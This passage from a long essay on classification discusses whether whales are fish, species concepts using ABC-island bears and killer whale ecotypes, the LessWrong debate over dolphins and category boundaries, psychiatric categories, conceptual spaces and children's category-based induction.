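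In another review titled *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Wilson (2004) asks why a change of meaning should rule out a discovery. The case of whales seems to have involved both. Anatomists discovered that whales share their internal traits with land mammals, and geneticists and palaeontologists later discovered which land mammals are their nearest relatives. People decided to use the word "fish" in a way that excludes whales, partly because of what the anatomists had found.

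Mark Sainsbury, in "Fishy business" (2014), argues that both answers raise problems. If "fish" meant the same in 1818 as it does now, the New Yorkers who called whales fish were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that a community's use of a word determines its meaning. If the meaning has changed, we don't disagree with them, any more than two people disagree when one says that banks lend money and the other says that banks are muddy. Yet it feels as if we do, and the two sides in court seemed to disagree with each other.

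Phillips answers in *Cetacean semantics* that the dispute was only about the wording of a statute, but was still real, with money at stake. In 1893 the US Supreme Court similarly held that tomatoes were vegetables for tariff purposes, while accepting that botanists call them fruit. This accounts for the trial, but doesn't explain why people with no interest in the statute still feel that the New Yorkers were wrong about whales.

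Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña try to explain that feeling. They say that people use some words strictly and others tolerantly. "Dead" is a strict word, so doctors who once pronounced patients dead when they could have been revived were wrong, even if they used the word as everyone did at the time. "Fruit" is more tolerant, because a botanist who counts tomatoes as fruit can still leave them out of a fruit salad. They argue that "fish" was once tolerant but has become almost as strict as "dead", so people today judge the 1818 usage as they would judge the doctors' mistake. They attribute the shift partly to Linnaeus and partly to a moral change. People who have watched films about whales caring for their young do not want to class whales with animals that are normally caught and eaten.

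The moral part of this history is speculative. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña concede that people had largely stopped calling whales fish before the campaign to save whales began, so the campaign can explain at most why the old usage now seems so wrong. They also offer no evidence about how attitudes to whaling affect what people call whales. The standard Dutch word for a whale is still *walvis*, or "whale-fish", though Dutch speakers know that whales are mammals.

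Their distinction between strict and tolerant words is more useful than the history, and it suggests a way out of Sainsbury's dilemma. A doctor who pronounces a living patient dead has a false belief about the patient, but a New Yorker who called whales fish while accepting that they have lungs and give milk need not have had any false belief about whales. We can therefore say that the meaning of "fish" has changed and still explain the sense of disagreement, which is about how to use the word.

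### Species and the bears of the ABC islands

Biologists can do without "fish" fairly easily, but they use species to count, compare and protect animals. They do not agree on what a species is. Taylor cites two lists of 32 definitions each, neither presented as complete, and works with three concepts. The biological concept defines a species as a set of populations that can exchange genes fairly freely with one another but not with other populations. The ecological concept defines it as a lineage whose members share a niche, meaning roughly the pressures they face and the traits and behaviour they use to cope. The phylogenetic concept sorts organisms by ancestry.

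His test case is the bears of Admiralty, Baranof and Chichagof, the "ABC" islands of south-east Alaska. These bears have brown fur and live like other brown bears. But their mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes that mammals inherit only from their mothers, resembles that of polar bears. This is because they descend from female polar bears that mated with male brown bears.

According to Taylor, the ABC bears can breed with both brown and polar bears, so the biological concept puts all three in one species. The ecological concept groups them with brown bears only, because they share brown bears' adaptations, not polar bears'. He thinks biologists need both groupings. To learn how white fur and well-insulated dens help a bear survive on Arctic ice, they should study the bears that live there and leave out the ABC bears, but to explain how brown fur came to be combined with polar bear mitochondria,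 they have to consider every population that contributed genes.

The example is weaker than it appears. Under the biological concept, as Taylor defines it, two populations are separate species if gene flow between them is highly restricted, even if they sometimes interbreed. He relies on a 2013 study in which James Cahill and colleagues estimated that polar bears had contributed less than 1 per cent of an ABC bear's ordinary chromosomes and 6.5 per cent of its X chromosome. One would expect this pattern if polar bears had once lived on the islands and male brown bears had kept arriving. Each generation of newcomers would have replaced more of the polar bears' ordinary chromosomes. They would have replaced the X more slowly, because a father passes his X only to his daughters, and would not have replaced the mitochondria, which come from the mother.

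The ABC bears have lost so much of their polar bear DNA that nearly all of their genome is now brown bear. Zoologists who use the biological species concept generally treat brown and polar bears as two species that occasionally interbreed, which makes the ABC bears brown bears under that concept too. To explain the ABC bears' mitochondria, a biologist needs to know that the two species once interbred, but doesn't need to treat them as one species.

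The ABC bears are hard to classify by ancestry. A family tree based on mitochondrial DNA puts them beside polar bears, but one based on the rest of the genome puts them beside other brown bears. Both trees are accurate for the genes they describe, so a biologist must decide which genes to follow. Following most of the genome is sensible.

### Resident and Bigg's killer whales

Killer whales raise the question of species more sharply, because two groups of them, the residents and the transients, live in the same waters and hardly mix. Biologists have traditionally treated all killer whales as one species, *Orcinus orca*, and divided those of the North Pacific into three ecotypes, or populations with distinct features suited to their way of life. The third ecotype, the offshores, is less well known. The transients are also called Bigg's killer whales, after the Canadian biologist Michael Bigg.

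Resident killer whales eat fish, especially salmon, while Bigg's whales hunt seals, porpoises and other marine mammals. Knudson writes in *Severed Fin Reveals Rare Killer Whale Cannibalism* that residents live in large, close families, whereas Bigg's whales travel in smaller, looser groups and often leave their families when young.

Their calls differ too. Each resident family has its own dialect, which the young learn from their relatives, and residents call often while they hunt. Bigg's whales are mostly silent until after a kill, because seals and porpoises would hear them coming. When researchers played recordings to harbour seals off British Columbia, the seals reacted strongly to the calls of Bigg's whales and largely ignored those of the local residents. They also reacted to the calls of fish-eating killer whales from elsewhere, so they had probably learned which calls were harmless.

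Resident and Bigg's whales do not socialise or, as far as anyone knows, interbreed. They seem able to interbreed, since killer whales from Iceland have had calves with both residents and Bigg's whales in marine parks. Wild whales appear to choose mates from their own group, and the two groups' genomes have diverged as a result. Geneticists estimate that the Bigg's lineage split from other killer whales roughly 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. Knudson reports that the ancestors of Bigg's whales came to the North Pacific from the Atlantic once the water was free of ice, and that the residents' ancestors arrived later.

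In 2024 a team led by Phillip Morin, a geneticist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, proposed making the two groups separate species. The team cited differences in genomes, skulls, diet and behaviour, and revived two names from 1869, *Orcinus rectipinnus* for Bigg's whales and *Orcinus ater* for residents. The Society for Marine Mammalogy, which keeps the most widely used list of marine mammals, provisionally listed them as subspecies instead, pending a worldwide review of killer whales.

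That review is worth waiting for because residents may turn out to have branched off from within the remaining killer whales. Making them a species would then leave *Orcinus orca* paraphyletic, just as leaving out the land vertebrates does to fish. The case for separating Bigg's whales is stronger, since they seem to be one of the oldest branches. Separating them also fits the biological concept well, if the test is whether animals interbreed in the wild rather than whether they could in captivity.

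More recent evidence suggests that Bigg's whales sometimes eat residents. In 2022 and 2024, severed killer whale fins with the tooth marks of other killer whales turned up on Bering Island, off Russia's Pacific coast. Knudson reports that genetic tests showed that both came from residents. Olga Filatova, a whale researcher at the University of Southern Denmark who co-wrote the study, says that for Bigg's whales residents are "simply prey". She thinks the two groups almost certainly do not see themselves as one species, but she expects them to become separate species only at some point in the future, a more cautious position than Morin's proposal.

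The physical evidence is only two fins, and their tooth marks show that one killer whale bit another but may not show whether the victim was still alive. Even a definite kill would be weak evidence of separate species, since pike and polar bears also eat their own kind. Filatova's team also suggests that residents keep to large families as a defence against Bigg's whales. This is reasonable, and the victim of one attack died within days of a gathering at which the residents had spread out. But attacks seem to be very rare, and families that fish together may have other reasons to stay together.

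Biologists can at least tell which group a whale belongs to from its behaviour, and differences in behaviour helped them notice that there were two groups. They can also tell from DNA, which Filatova's team had to use because they could not observe a whale's diet or calls from a severed fin.

Whether behaviour also defines the groups depends on the species concept. Under the ecological concept it partly does, since hunting mammals is a large part of the Bigg's whales' niche. But this can only be true of the population as a whole, because a Bigg's whale that starts eating fish does not become a resident. In 1970 a crew caught several Bigg's whales off Vancouver Island for marine parks. Three refused to eat fish for about eleven weeks, and one died. The other two then began to eat salmon, but after they returned to the sea, observers saw them hunting mammals again.

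The evidence best supports the view that behaviour keeps resident and Bigg's killer whales separate. If their ancestors reached the Pacific at different times, behaviour probably did not start the split. But the two groups now share the same water, with no physical barrier to mating, and they seem to stay separate because young whales learn from their families what to eat, which calls to make and which whales to associate with. This fits Boyd's account of kinds, with learning as the mechanism. If the two groups began to mate regularly, their genomes would start to merge, as those of polar and brown bears did on the ABC islands.

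## Dolphins as points in a space of traits

Resident and Bigg's killer whales differ in their genomes, skulls, calls and diet. To say how different they are overall, a biologist has to add up these differences. One way is to give every trait its own dimension, treat each animal as a point, and see which points lie close together. Between 2008 and 2021, a group of writers argued over this idea on blogs and on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, usually with dolphins as their example.

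Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, started the argument. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, the programmer Zack Davis and Nate Soares, who ran the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, joined later. Alexander and Davis also had gender categories in mind, while Soares said he did not.

### Yudkowsky's clusters

In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a space with one dimension for every trait, meaning any property of an object that someone could record. He starts with colours, using three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Blue is (0, 0, 5), blue-green is (0, 3, 2) and red is (5, 0, 0). The squared distance between two colours is the sum of the squared differences on each dimension. This is 18 for blue and blue-green and 50 for blue and red, which matches the impression that blue is closer to blue-green than to red.

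Animals need many more dimensions. A robin has a mass, a volume, a shape, a top flying speed and millions of letters of DNA. Robins form a tight cluster in this space, with sparrows and pigeons nearby, eagles and falcons a little further off, and penguins and ostriches at the edge. Yudkowsky thinks people notice such clusters first and then form categories to match. There doesn't have to be a trait that all birds and only birds have. "Feathered flying things" is a decent definition because a listener can use it to find the right cluster, even though penguins don't fly. This view is close to Boyd's account of kinds, but it leaves out the mechanism that makes the properties occur together.

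In another post from the same year, Yudkowsky imagined someone who defines "fish" by listing salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout, and who insists that a list cannot be wrong. In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Davis quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the person should "stop playing nitwit games" and take dolphins off the list.

Thingspace alone does not justify that reply. Yudkowsky arranges the birds using a measure of distance chosen to match, as closely as possible, how similar they seem to people. To someone who has only watched dolphins from a boat, they may seem very similar to tuna. A map based on that person's impressions would put the two close together, so Yudkowsky needs another reason to call the list a mistake.

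### The choice of coordinates

Davis later gave an example with three imaginary objects and ten traits, in the comments on his post *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021).

| Object | Each of traits 1 to 3 | Each of traits 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 2 |
| w | 3 | 0 |

We can think of u as a dolphin, v as a tuna and w as a cow, each described by three traits of outward shape and seven of internal structure. Davis says speakers of a rich language will want one word for u and v, which match on the three outward traits, and another for u and w, which match on the seven internal ones. He expects people to use the second word more often because it covers more traits.

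At first, the distances support his view. The squared distance from u to v is the sum of seven differences of 2, each squared, or 28. From u to w there are only three such differences, which give 12, so u is nearer to w. Multiplying the first three traits by a number k changes the squared distance from u to w to 12k² but leaves the distance from u to v the same, so u is nearer to v once k is more than about 1.53. Switching those traits from metres to feet multiplies them by 3.28, which is enough to make the dolphin nearer to the tuna than to the cow.

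Davis could answer that he was counting matches, not measuring distances, and that seven matches are more than three whatever the units. But the count depends on how someone divides up the traits. If a naturalist records each of the first three traits in three slightly different ways, u and v have nine matches and u and w still have seven. Yudkowsky's own space has this problem, since it has separate dimensions for mass, volume and density, and any two of these determine the third.

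Statisticians have partial remedies. They often divide each trait by how much it varies, which removes the effect of units, but in Davis's example all ten traits vary equally, so u stays with w. Statisticians can also discount traits that rise and fall together. If they calculate this correction from u, v and w alone, all three objects end up equally far apart, because three objects are too few to separate similarity from double counting. The correction works better with thousands of animals, but the result then depends on which animals are in the sample.

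The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a more general result in the 1960s, now known as the ugly duckling theorem. Every pair of objects shares the same number of traits if one counts every possible trait, including odd ones such as "is either a trout or a cow". For example, there are eight ways to pick some, all or none of a trout, a dolphin and a cow, and each way corresponds to a possible trait. The dolphin and the cow share two of these traits, the one that only they have and the one that all three animals have. The dolphin and the trout also share two. To call two things especially alike, one has to leave out some traits or give some more weight than others.

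Biologists met the same difficulty in the 1950s and 1960s, when some of them tried to classify organisms by overall similarity, giving every recorded trait equal weight. The resulting groups could depend on which traits they listed and how they measured distance, which was one reason most taxonomists came to prefer family trees.

### Solomon's two ministries

Alexander thinks purposes should settle such choices. In a 2014 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, he imagines a time traveller who tells King Solomon that a whale is a *behemah*, like a cow, and not a *dag*, like a herring. Solomon replies that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea. The traveller brings up genes and the tiny hairs on a whale's skin. Solomon doesn't care about the hairs, because he has to decide which ministry should handle whale oil. His Ministry of Dag is on the coast and has ships, while his Ministry of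 Behemah is inland and has hunters on horseback.

Alexander concludes that nobody can be factually wrong about where a category ends. It is a fact that whales have tiny hairs, but whether they are fish is negotiable. He would call a category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids stupid because it serves no conceivable purpose, but not false. He compares categories to national borders, which can be good or bad for someone's aims but cannot be untrue. He thinks biologists settled awkward cases such as the whale by fiat when they made genetics the tiebreaker, and that Solomon could just as well have picked habitat.

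This does not fit the history well. Linnaeus moved whales into the mammals because of their internal traits, long before anyone could compare genes.

The comparison with borders also omits that a border creates some of the facts about the land inside it. Turkish law applies to a village because it is in Turkey, and California's law on endangered species applies to bumblebees because the state counts them as fish. Solomon can similarly put his sailors in charge of whales by calling whales *dag*, but he cannot give them gills. If his sailors expect whales to stay under water as long as herring do, they will miss whales surfacing to breathe.

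Alexander can accept this, because he agrees that each trait is a matter of fact. He and Davis disagree about how far people can separate a category from the expectations that come with it. Davis thinks the categories people actually use consist largely of such expectations, so nobody can redraw a boundary in their own mind and go on making the same predictions. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021) gives the example of someone who saw an animal at the beach and emails a friend the one word "dolphin" instead of a full description. The friend can infer the rest, but could infer much less if "dolphin" also covered tuna.

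Alexander's essay illustrates this filling-in with planets, which tend to be large and round, with regular orbits that they have cleared of debris. Someone could in principle learn how each of these traits bears on every other, but people instead infer the category "planet" from a few traits and then infer the remaining traits from the category. This shortcut works as long as the traits go together, and becomes awkward with Pluto, which has only some of them.

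### The genome as a common cause

Davis's main argument uses conditional independence to explain when the shortcut is a good one. Two traits are conditionally independent given a third fact if someone who knows that fact can learn nothing more about either trait from the other.

Suppose a student goes through blurry photographs of 100 dolphins and 100 tuna, and notes whether each animal has a blowhole and whether it has flippers. She gets each trait wrong for one animal in ten, and a mistake about one trait does not make a mistake about the other more likely.

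| Animals | Both noted | Only blowhole noted | Only flippers noted | Neither noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dolphins | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 tuna | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Half of all the animals in her notes have flippers, but 82 of the 100 with a blowhole do, so a blowhole is good evidence of flippers when she doesn't know the species. Among the dolphins, 81 of the 90 with a blowhole have flippers, as do 9 of the 10 without one. Both figures are 90 per cent, so once she knows that an animal is a dolphin, knowing whether it has a blowhole doesn't help her predict whether it has flippers.

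Davis argues in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* that dolphin DNA plays this part for real blowholes and flippers. The DNA causes a dolphin to grow both, and neither trait causes the other. Someone on a boat cannot see the DNA, so for them it is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains why the observed traits go together. Davis credits the researcher John Wentworth with the idea that conditional independence is important. Wentworth has since helped develop this idea into a theory of "natural latents", categories that different learners should converge on.

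The argument requires that nothing else connects the traits. If fog had spoiled some of the student's photographs, she would often have missed both the blowhole and the flippers, and the two would no longer have been independent among dolphins. Real animals have many such connections. For example, longer dolphins are heavier, so length still helps predict weight even when the species is known. The genome therefore accounts for much of the dependence between traits, but not all of it.

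Conditional independence deals with part of the problem of coordinates. Switching from metres to feet changes distances, but it cannot make two independent traits dependent. Double counting also becomes easier to spot, because three versions of the same measurement stay correlated even among dolphins. Davis considers conditional independence a deeper explanation than clusters because it explains why there are clusters to find. He admits that it doesn't explain where the traits come from.

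Davis adds that a good category predicts traits that nobody used to form it. Textbooks can give the number of bones in the human skeleton as 206, although nobody has counted most people's bones. Complicated body parts depend on many genes, and natural selection usually has to spread one useful variant through a population before it can favour another that relies on it. Members of a species therefore share the same basic design. Davis does not know how many bones a dolphin has, but he is confident that nearly all members of one dolphin species have the same number.

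Grouping whales with cows passes a similar test. Mature red blood cells have no nucleus in whales and cows but have one in tuna. Linnaeus did not use this trait for his grouping, but someone who trusted the grouping would have correctly predicted that whales and cows share it.

### Habitat as a common cause

One commenter on *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* pointed out that living in water, like ancestry, is a common cause of traits. Ancestry explains why dolphins breathe air, but explaining why dolphins and fish both swim by bending their bodies requires knowing how water behaves when something moves through it.

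Adding two land animals to the dolphin and the tuna makes it easier to compare the two causes.

| Animal | Streamlined | Fins or flippers | Gives milk | Three bones in the middle ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dolphin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cow | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lizard | no | no | no | no |

Neither category alone makes all four traits independent. Among mammals, streamlining is still excellent evidence of flippers, because the dolphin has both and the cow has neither. Among swimmers, milk is still excellent evidence of three ear bones. Someone who knows whether an animal is a mammal and whether it swims can predict all four traits, which is why statisticians have models that sort the same animals in several ways at once.

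Davis's argument is therefore much stronger for "dolphin" than for "mammal". A dolphin's genome accounts for its flippers as well as its milk, so knowing that an animal is a dolphin is enough to predict every trait in the table. But the dispute was over two broader categories, one that groups dolphins with cows and one that groups them with tuna, and each leaves some traits unexplained. To prefer the mammal category, Davis has to claim that mammals share many more traits than swimmers do, including traits that nobody has yet recorded. That is very probably true, but anatomists had to discover it, because it doesn't follow from conditional independence.

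Davis agrees that swimmers have things in common and suggests calling them "sea creatures". He thinks the category soon stops being useful, because swimmers with gills differ from those with blowholes in far more than how they breathe. He is right, although the category does predict a little more than its definition. For example, many dolphins and tuna have dark backs and pale bellies, which make them harder to see from above and below.

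Another commenter objected that genes are "cyclical with niche". A single dolphin's genome comes before its niche, but over many generations life in the sea has made some dolphin genes more common than others.

```
ancestors ──┐
            ├──> genome ──> flippers, blowhole, milk
habitat ────┘
```

Whether the genome is the root of the diagram depends on how far back one starts. This does not affect Davis's claim about conditional independence. Someone who knew a dolphin's whole genome and what it did would learn little more about its anatomy from finding out what its ancestors were or where they lived. But ancestry and habitat both helped to shape the genome, so the genome is not evidence for ancestry over habitat. Dolphin DNA resembles cow DNA far more than it resembles tuna DNA, but most letters of DNA have little or no effect on the body, so counting matching letters again raises the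 question of how much weight to give each one.

### Soares's dilemma

In a half-joking Twitter thread in June 2021, which Davis quotes at length in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Soares attacked the usual sense of "fish". He wrote that believing dolphins aren't fish takes "staggering" mental gymnastics. He argued that if "fish" is defined by ancestry, it should be a clade, which would include dolphins. If it is defined by outward traits that people care about, it should mean swimming animals, which also include dolphins. On this view, a child who calls a whale a fish is right, and an adult who objects that its ancestors were hairy is being pedantic.

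The dilemma leaves out the sense of "fish" that most people use, a vertebrate that lives in water, has fins and breathes with gills. This definition excludes dolphins. The group it describes isn't a clade, but Davis sees nothing wrong with that. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* he says that a paraphyletic group can be worth naming when the excluded branch has changed a great deal, as land vertebrates did in adapting to life out of water. Other examples are monkeys without apes and reptiles without birds.

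He does expect good categories to be connected on the family tree. The line from a shark to a trout through their common ancestor passes only through fish, but the line from a trout to a dolphin passes through animals that walked on land. A group of fish and dolphins that leaves those animals out therefore has a gap in it. He doesn't treat even this as a strict rule, and he doesn't think the tree could replace knowledge of the animals. A biologist who received the family tree of life on another planet, showing only dates and names, could not tell which branches deserved names of their own.

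Davis also doesn't object to a second, looser sense of "fish" that covers everything living in the water. Dictionaries already list one. "Water" has a sense that includes ice and another that doesn't, and people rarely get confused. He objects to Soares's wish to replace the narrower sense with technical terms such as Agnatha, the jawless fish, which don't cover the same animals.

Soares replied that he had not wholeheartedly believed his own argument and that he largely agreed with Davis. He no longer had a firm view about "fish". He also withdrew his claim that the gymnastics were staggering in themselves, and said he had been staggered that hardly anyone noticed them. He still found it inconsistent to count whales as even-toed ungulates but not as lobe-finned fish, the branch that includes lungfish and land vertebrates. He also thought a word that covers lungfish and lampreys (jawless,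 eel-shaped fish) but not sea turtles was of little use when watching a documentary about the sea.

The remaining complaint has some force, but a word that took in turtles would no longer tell the viewer which animals have gills.

### Another billion years of convergence

Alexander put a harder case to Davis in the comments on *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*. Just after the ancestors of whales split from those of other land mammals, they might have resembled land mammals in 99 per cent of ways and fish in 1 per cent. He supposed that the figures are 85 and 15 per cent today, and that they might be 1 and 99 per cent after a billion more years of convergent evolution. Alexander asked whether Davis would still class whales by their ancestry when ancestry gave almost no useful information. If not, there might be a long period in which people could classify whales either way, and he asked how Davis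 knew that it hadn't already begun.

Davis answered that he would not insist on ancestry in that case, because he wants categories that give useful information and had never meant that relatedness matters for its own sake. He also agreed that there would be no single day on which whales became fish. People should use whichever category works better for their predictions and decisions, but he added that they can be wrong about which one that is.

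This concession is important because it makes ancestry a guide to similarity, not the definition of it. But it doesn't support the view that whales are fish today. On Alexander's own figures, someone who guesses a whale's unknown traits from those of a land mammal will be right about 85% of the time, compared with about 15% for someone who guesses from those of a fish. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody could measure the real ones without first deciding how to count traits. But in the period they describe, classing whales as mammals is still a much better guide to most of their traits.

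Fossils give some idea of how far convergence goes. Ichthyosaurs were reptiles that returned to the sea around 250 million years ago, and many of them came to look much like dolphins. They lasted more than 150 million years and, as far as anyone can tell, kept breathing air. Whales have not evolved gills either. Body shape seems to change much more readily than the basic plan of the internal organs, so there is no good reason to expect whales to become like fish in 99 per cent of ways, even if the oceans last another billion years.

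Alexander suggested that crabs are already in the position of his future whales. Crustaceans have evolved the flat, wide body of a crab, with the tail folded underneath, at least five times. King crabs, for instance, probably descend from hermit crabs rather than from true crabs. One commenter suspected Alexander knew the claim only as a fun fact from the internet.

Crabs are a poor match for the whale case. The animals that converged on the crab form were all decapods, the group that also includes shrimps and lobsters, so they already shared most of their anatomy. Some differences still reflect their separate ancestry. A true crab usually walks on four pairs of legs, while a king crab appears to have only three, because the last pair is tiny and tucked away. A female king crab also has a lopsided abdomen, as a hermit crab does. The word "crab" is useful to a cook or a diver, but someone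 dissecting a king crab will learn more from knowing about hermit crabs.

Trees are a much better example for Alexander's case. Plants have evolved into trees many times, and an apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. Yet someone who knows only that a plant is a tree can expect it to live for many years, cast shade, give birds somewhere to nest and damage a house if it falls on one. Every tall plant has to hold its leaves up and get water to them, and many other traits follow from that. Davis accepts trees, and possibly crabs, as categories that rest on convergence. The group that includes apple trees and pines is the right one for a forester planning a windbreak, but a plant breeder who wants to know which diseases an apple tree might catch will learn more from its relatives.

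### Illness by cause or by symptom

Davis drew a practical conclusion for psychiatry, where people also have to choose between sorting by outward signs and by what produces them. He was reacting to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Body Keeps the Score*, a book about trauma by the psychiatrist Bessel van der Kolk. In the review, Alexander describes four imaginary patients.

| Symptom | Caused by child abuse | Caused by genes |
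|---|---|---|
| Poor concentration | Alice | Bob |
| Tantrums | Carol | Dan |

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the standard American manual of mental disorders, which sorts them mainly by symptom. A psychiatrist using it would diagnose Alice and Bob with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and Carol and Dan with intermittent explosive disorder. Van der Kolk wanted to put Alice and Carol together under "developmental trauma disorder", but the association rejected his group's proposal. Alexander thinks this did not necessarily mean that the association took child abuse lightly, since it doesn't build its categories around causes.

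Davis says such a commitment should discredit the association. In his view, anyone choosing a treatment has to sort by cause at some point. Doctors distinguish bacterial from viral infections even when the symptoms are alike, because antibiotics work only on bacteria. A runner with a sore ankle wants to know whether it is a sprain or a stress fracture, because the two need different care.

One commenter replied that doctors treat a broken bone the same way whether the patient fell out of a tree or was hit by a rock. Another thought that much of psychiatry relieves symptoms without curing the underlying problem, and that symptoms may be the better guide for that kind of treatment.

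The examples of the infection and the broken bone are compatible if we separate causes that are still active from causes in the past. The bacteria and the fracture are still present, but the fall is over. Child abuse is also in the past. It matters for treatment if it has left Alice with a different problem from Bob's, or if it changes which treatment she responds to. Clinical trials would have to determine whether it does either. Similarly, a dolphin's land-dwelling ancestors are a guide to its anatomy because it still has the lungs it inherited from them.

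Alexander doubted that van der Kolk had shown as much as he claimed. Parents with a mental disorder may be more likely to abuse their children and may also pass on genes for the disorder, so a link between abuse and later illness doesn't prove that the abuse caused it. Davis replied that weak evidence would be a good reason to reject the new diagnosis, but a general policy against using causes would not.

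He is right about that, though the association's policy is less strict than it appears in the exchange. Its manual already defines post-traumatic stress disorder partly by cause, because a patient must have experienced or witnessed a traumatic event, or had comparable exposure to one. For most other disorders, nobody knows the causes well enough to sort by them.

Sorting by genes would not produce neat groups either. In *Ontology Of Psychiatric Conditions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that many of the genes that raise the risk of autism also raise the risk of schizophrenia. A psychiatrist who sorted patients by those genes would often group people with very different symptoms.

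The symptoms may also have no single cause. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) describes a model by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues in which symptoms cause one another. An angry boss puts someone in a low mood, which leads to suicidal thoughts and then guilt, and the guilt keeps the mood low long after the boss has calmed down. In this model, depression is a set of symptoms that strongly reinforce each other, with no sharp line between it and neighbouring conditions. In terms of Alexander's planets, the traits affect one another directly and there is nothing in the middle.

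If a hidden disease caused both poor sleep and low mood, a doctor who knew about the disease could not predict a patient's mood any better by also knowing how they slept, and curing the insomnia alone would not lift the mood. If poor sleep itself lowers mood, as the network model holds, curing it should help. Trials of insomnia treatment in depressed patients have tended to find some improvement in mood, which fits the network model, although the treatment might also act on mood directly. The relevant mechanism may therefore lie partly in the links between symptoms, which neither Davis nor the association's manual allows for.

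### Convex regions

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had worked out a more careful geometry of concepts before the dolphin debate began. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) he groups dimensions into domains such as colour, size and shape. He proposes that a natural property is a convex region of a single domain, meaning that any point between two points in the region is also in it. If two shades are red, any shade between them should be red too. "Grue" isn't a natural property because it mixes colour with dates, so it isn't a region of the colour domain. A concept such as "fish" combines regions from several domains, and how much each domain counts can change with context.

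Studies of colour give this proposal good support. The linguist Gerhard Jäger analysed how speakers of 110 languages name colours and found that their categories are mostly convex, or close to it. Researchers can also map colours without asking for names, by testing how well people tell shades apart, but nobody has an equally good way to lay out a space of animals.

Convexity has an advantage over distance because a convex region stays convex when a dimension is stretched. But it doesn't settle where the dolphin belongs. Suppose the two dimensions are streamlining and milk, with the tuna, dolphin, cow and lizard at the corners of a square. One straight line separates the tuna and dolphin from the cow and lizard, and another separates the dolphin and cow from the tuna and lizard, so both groupings give convex regions. Convexity excludes only the third pairing, the dolphin with the lizard and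 the tuna with the cow, because the point halfway between the dolphin and the lizard is also halfway between the tuna and the cow, and it would have to belong to both groups.

Gärdenfors can draw the boundaries by choosing a typical member for each concept and assigning every other object to the nearest one. With ordinary distances, this always produces convex regions. The nearest typical member depends on the weight of each domain, so a dolphin may go with the trout when shape has a large weight and with the cow when internal organs do. His theory allows for this change, but the weights have to come from the context.

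In a 2025 critique, Scholz and Vosgerau tie the naturalness of a concept to interaction with the world instead. Such an approach could help answer the question Davis left open, about where the traits come from. People who fish learn to notice whether an animal takes bait, how it moves in a net and how long it survives on deck. These traits affect what happens when they act, which gives them a reason to choose those traits as the dimensions of a space.

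The space will not have the same dimensions for everyone, though. A vet and an engineer deal with different traits of a dolphin, so on this approach each could have a natural concept, and the two concepts would group the dolphin with different things.

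## How people and a statistical model classify the same animals

Psychologists can find out how someone groups animals by telling them a new fact about one animal and asking which others it is also true of. A person who hears that tuna have an unfamiliar disease or an odd kind of liver cannot answer from memory, so the answer depends on which animals they think are alike. Most people use more than one grouping, and a statistical model published in 2011 was designed to explain how they could learn several at once.

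### A shark that looks like a dolphin

For *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) tested four-year-olds because many psychologists thought children that age rely on appearances. In one of 20 problems, a child saw pictures of a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark. The experimenter said the fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water to breathe. The shark looked much more like the dolphin than the tropical fish, but the experimenter called it a fish and asked how it breathes.

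The 19 children in the main group followed the category rather than the appearance 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. None consistently went by appearance. Another 20 children, who saw only the third picture and heard no facts about the other two, got 53 per cent right, so the answers were not already common knowledge. Twenty undergraduates, given harder facts to reason about, followed the category 86 per cent of the time.

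Another 20 children saw the same three pictures but heard the experimenter call the shark a dolphin. On problems of this kind, they followed the look-alike 88 per cent of the time and the other animal 12 per cent. Changing one word therefore raised the second figure from 12 to 68 per cent.

To check whether the children had simply matched the words, Gelman and Markman gave 16 children problems in which the two members of a category had different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". These children still followed the category 63 per cent of the time. Another 16 children only had to choose a coloured dot for the third picture, a choice unrelated to what the animal is, and they followed the category 57 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With such small groups, the two results are too close to show much of a difference, as Gelman and Markman partly concede.

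The evidence on weight is better. The experimenter told 20 children that the tropical fish weighed 20 pounds and the dolphin 100, and then asked about the shark's weight. Size is a better guide to weight than category is, and the children followed category on only 49 per cent of such questions. Four children consistently went by appearance, which only one of 69 had done in the earlier studies, but another four consistently went by category. Some four-year-olds seem to know that whether an animal is a fish is a better guide to how it breathes than to what it weighs, but others have not worked this out.

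Some psychologists still think that young children reason mainly from similarity. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds learned to sort things into artificial categories correctly, but then used appearance instead of category to infer new facts. A defender of Gelman and Markman could reply that the children had no reason to expect members of a made-up category to share other properties, whereas they had heard adults use "fish" all their lives. That seems fair, but it makes Gelman and Markman's effect depend on what children have learned about particular words.

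The children also relied on adults to use those words well. The word "fish" helped them answer correctly about the shark because English speakers use it for animals with gills. A four-year-old in New York in 1818 who heard people call whales fish could have reasoned the same way and concluded that whales breathe underwater.

### Livers and zigzags

Adults group animals differently depending on the kind of property they are generalizing from one animal to another. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, ran three experiments to test whether people use different measures of similarity for different properties. In the first two, participants read that one kind of animal had a property and judged how likely another kind was to have it too.

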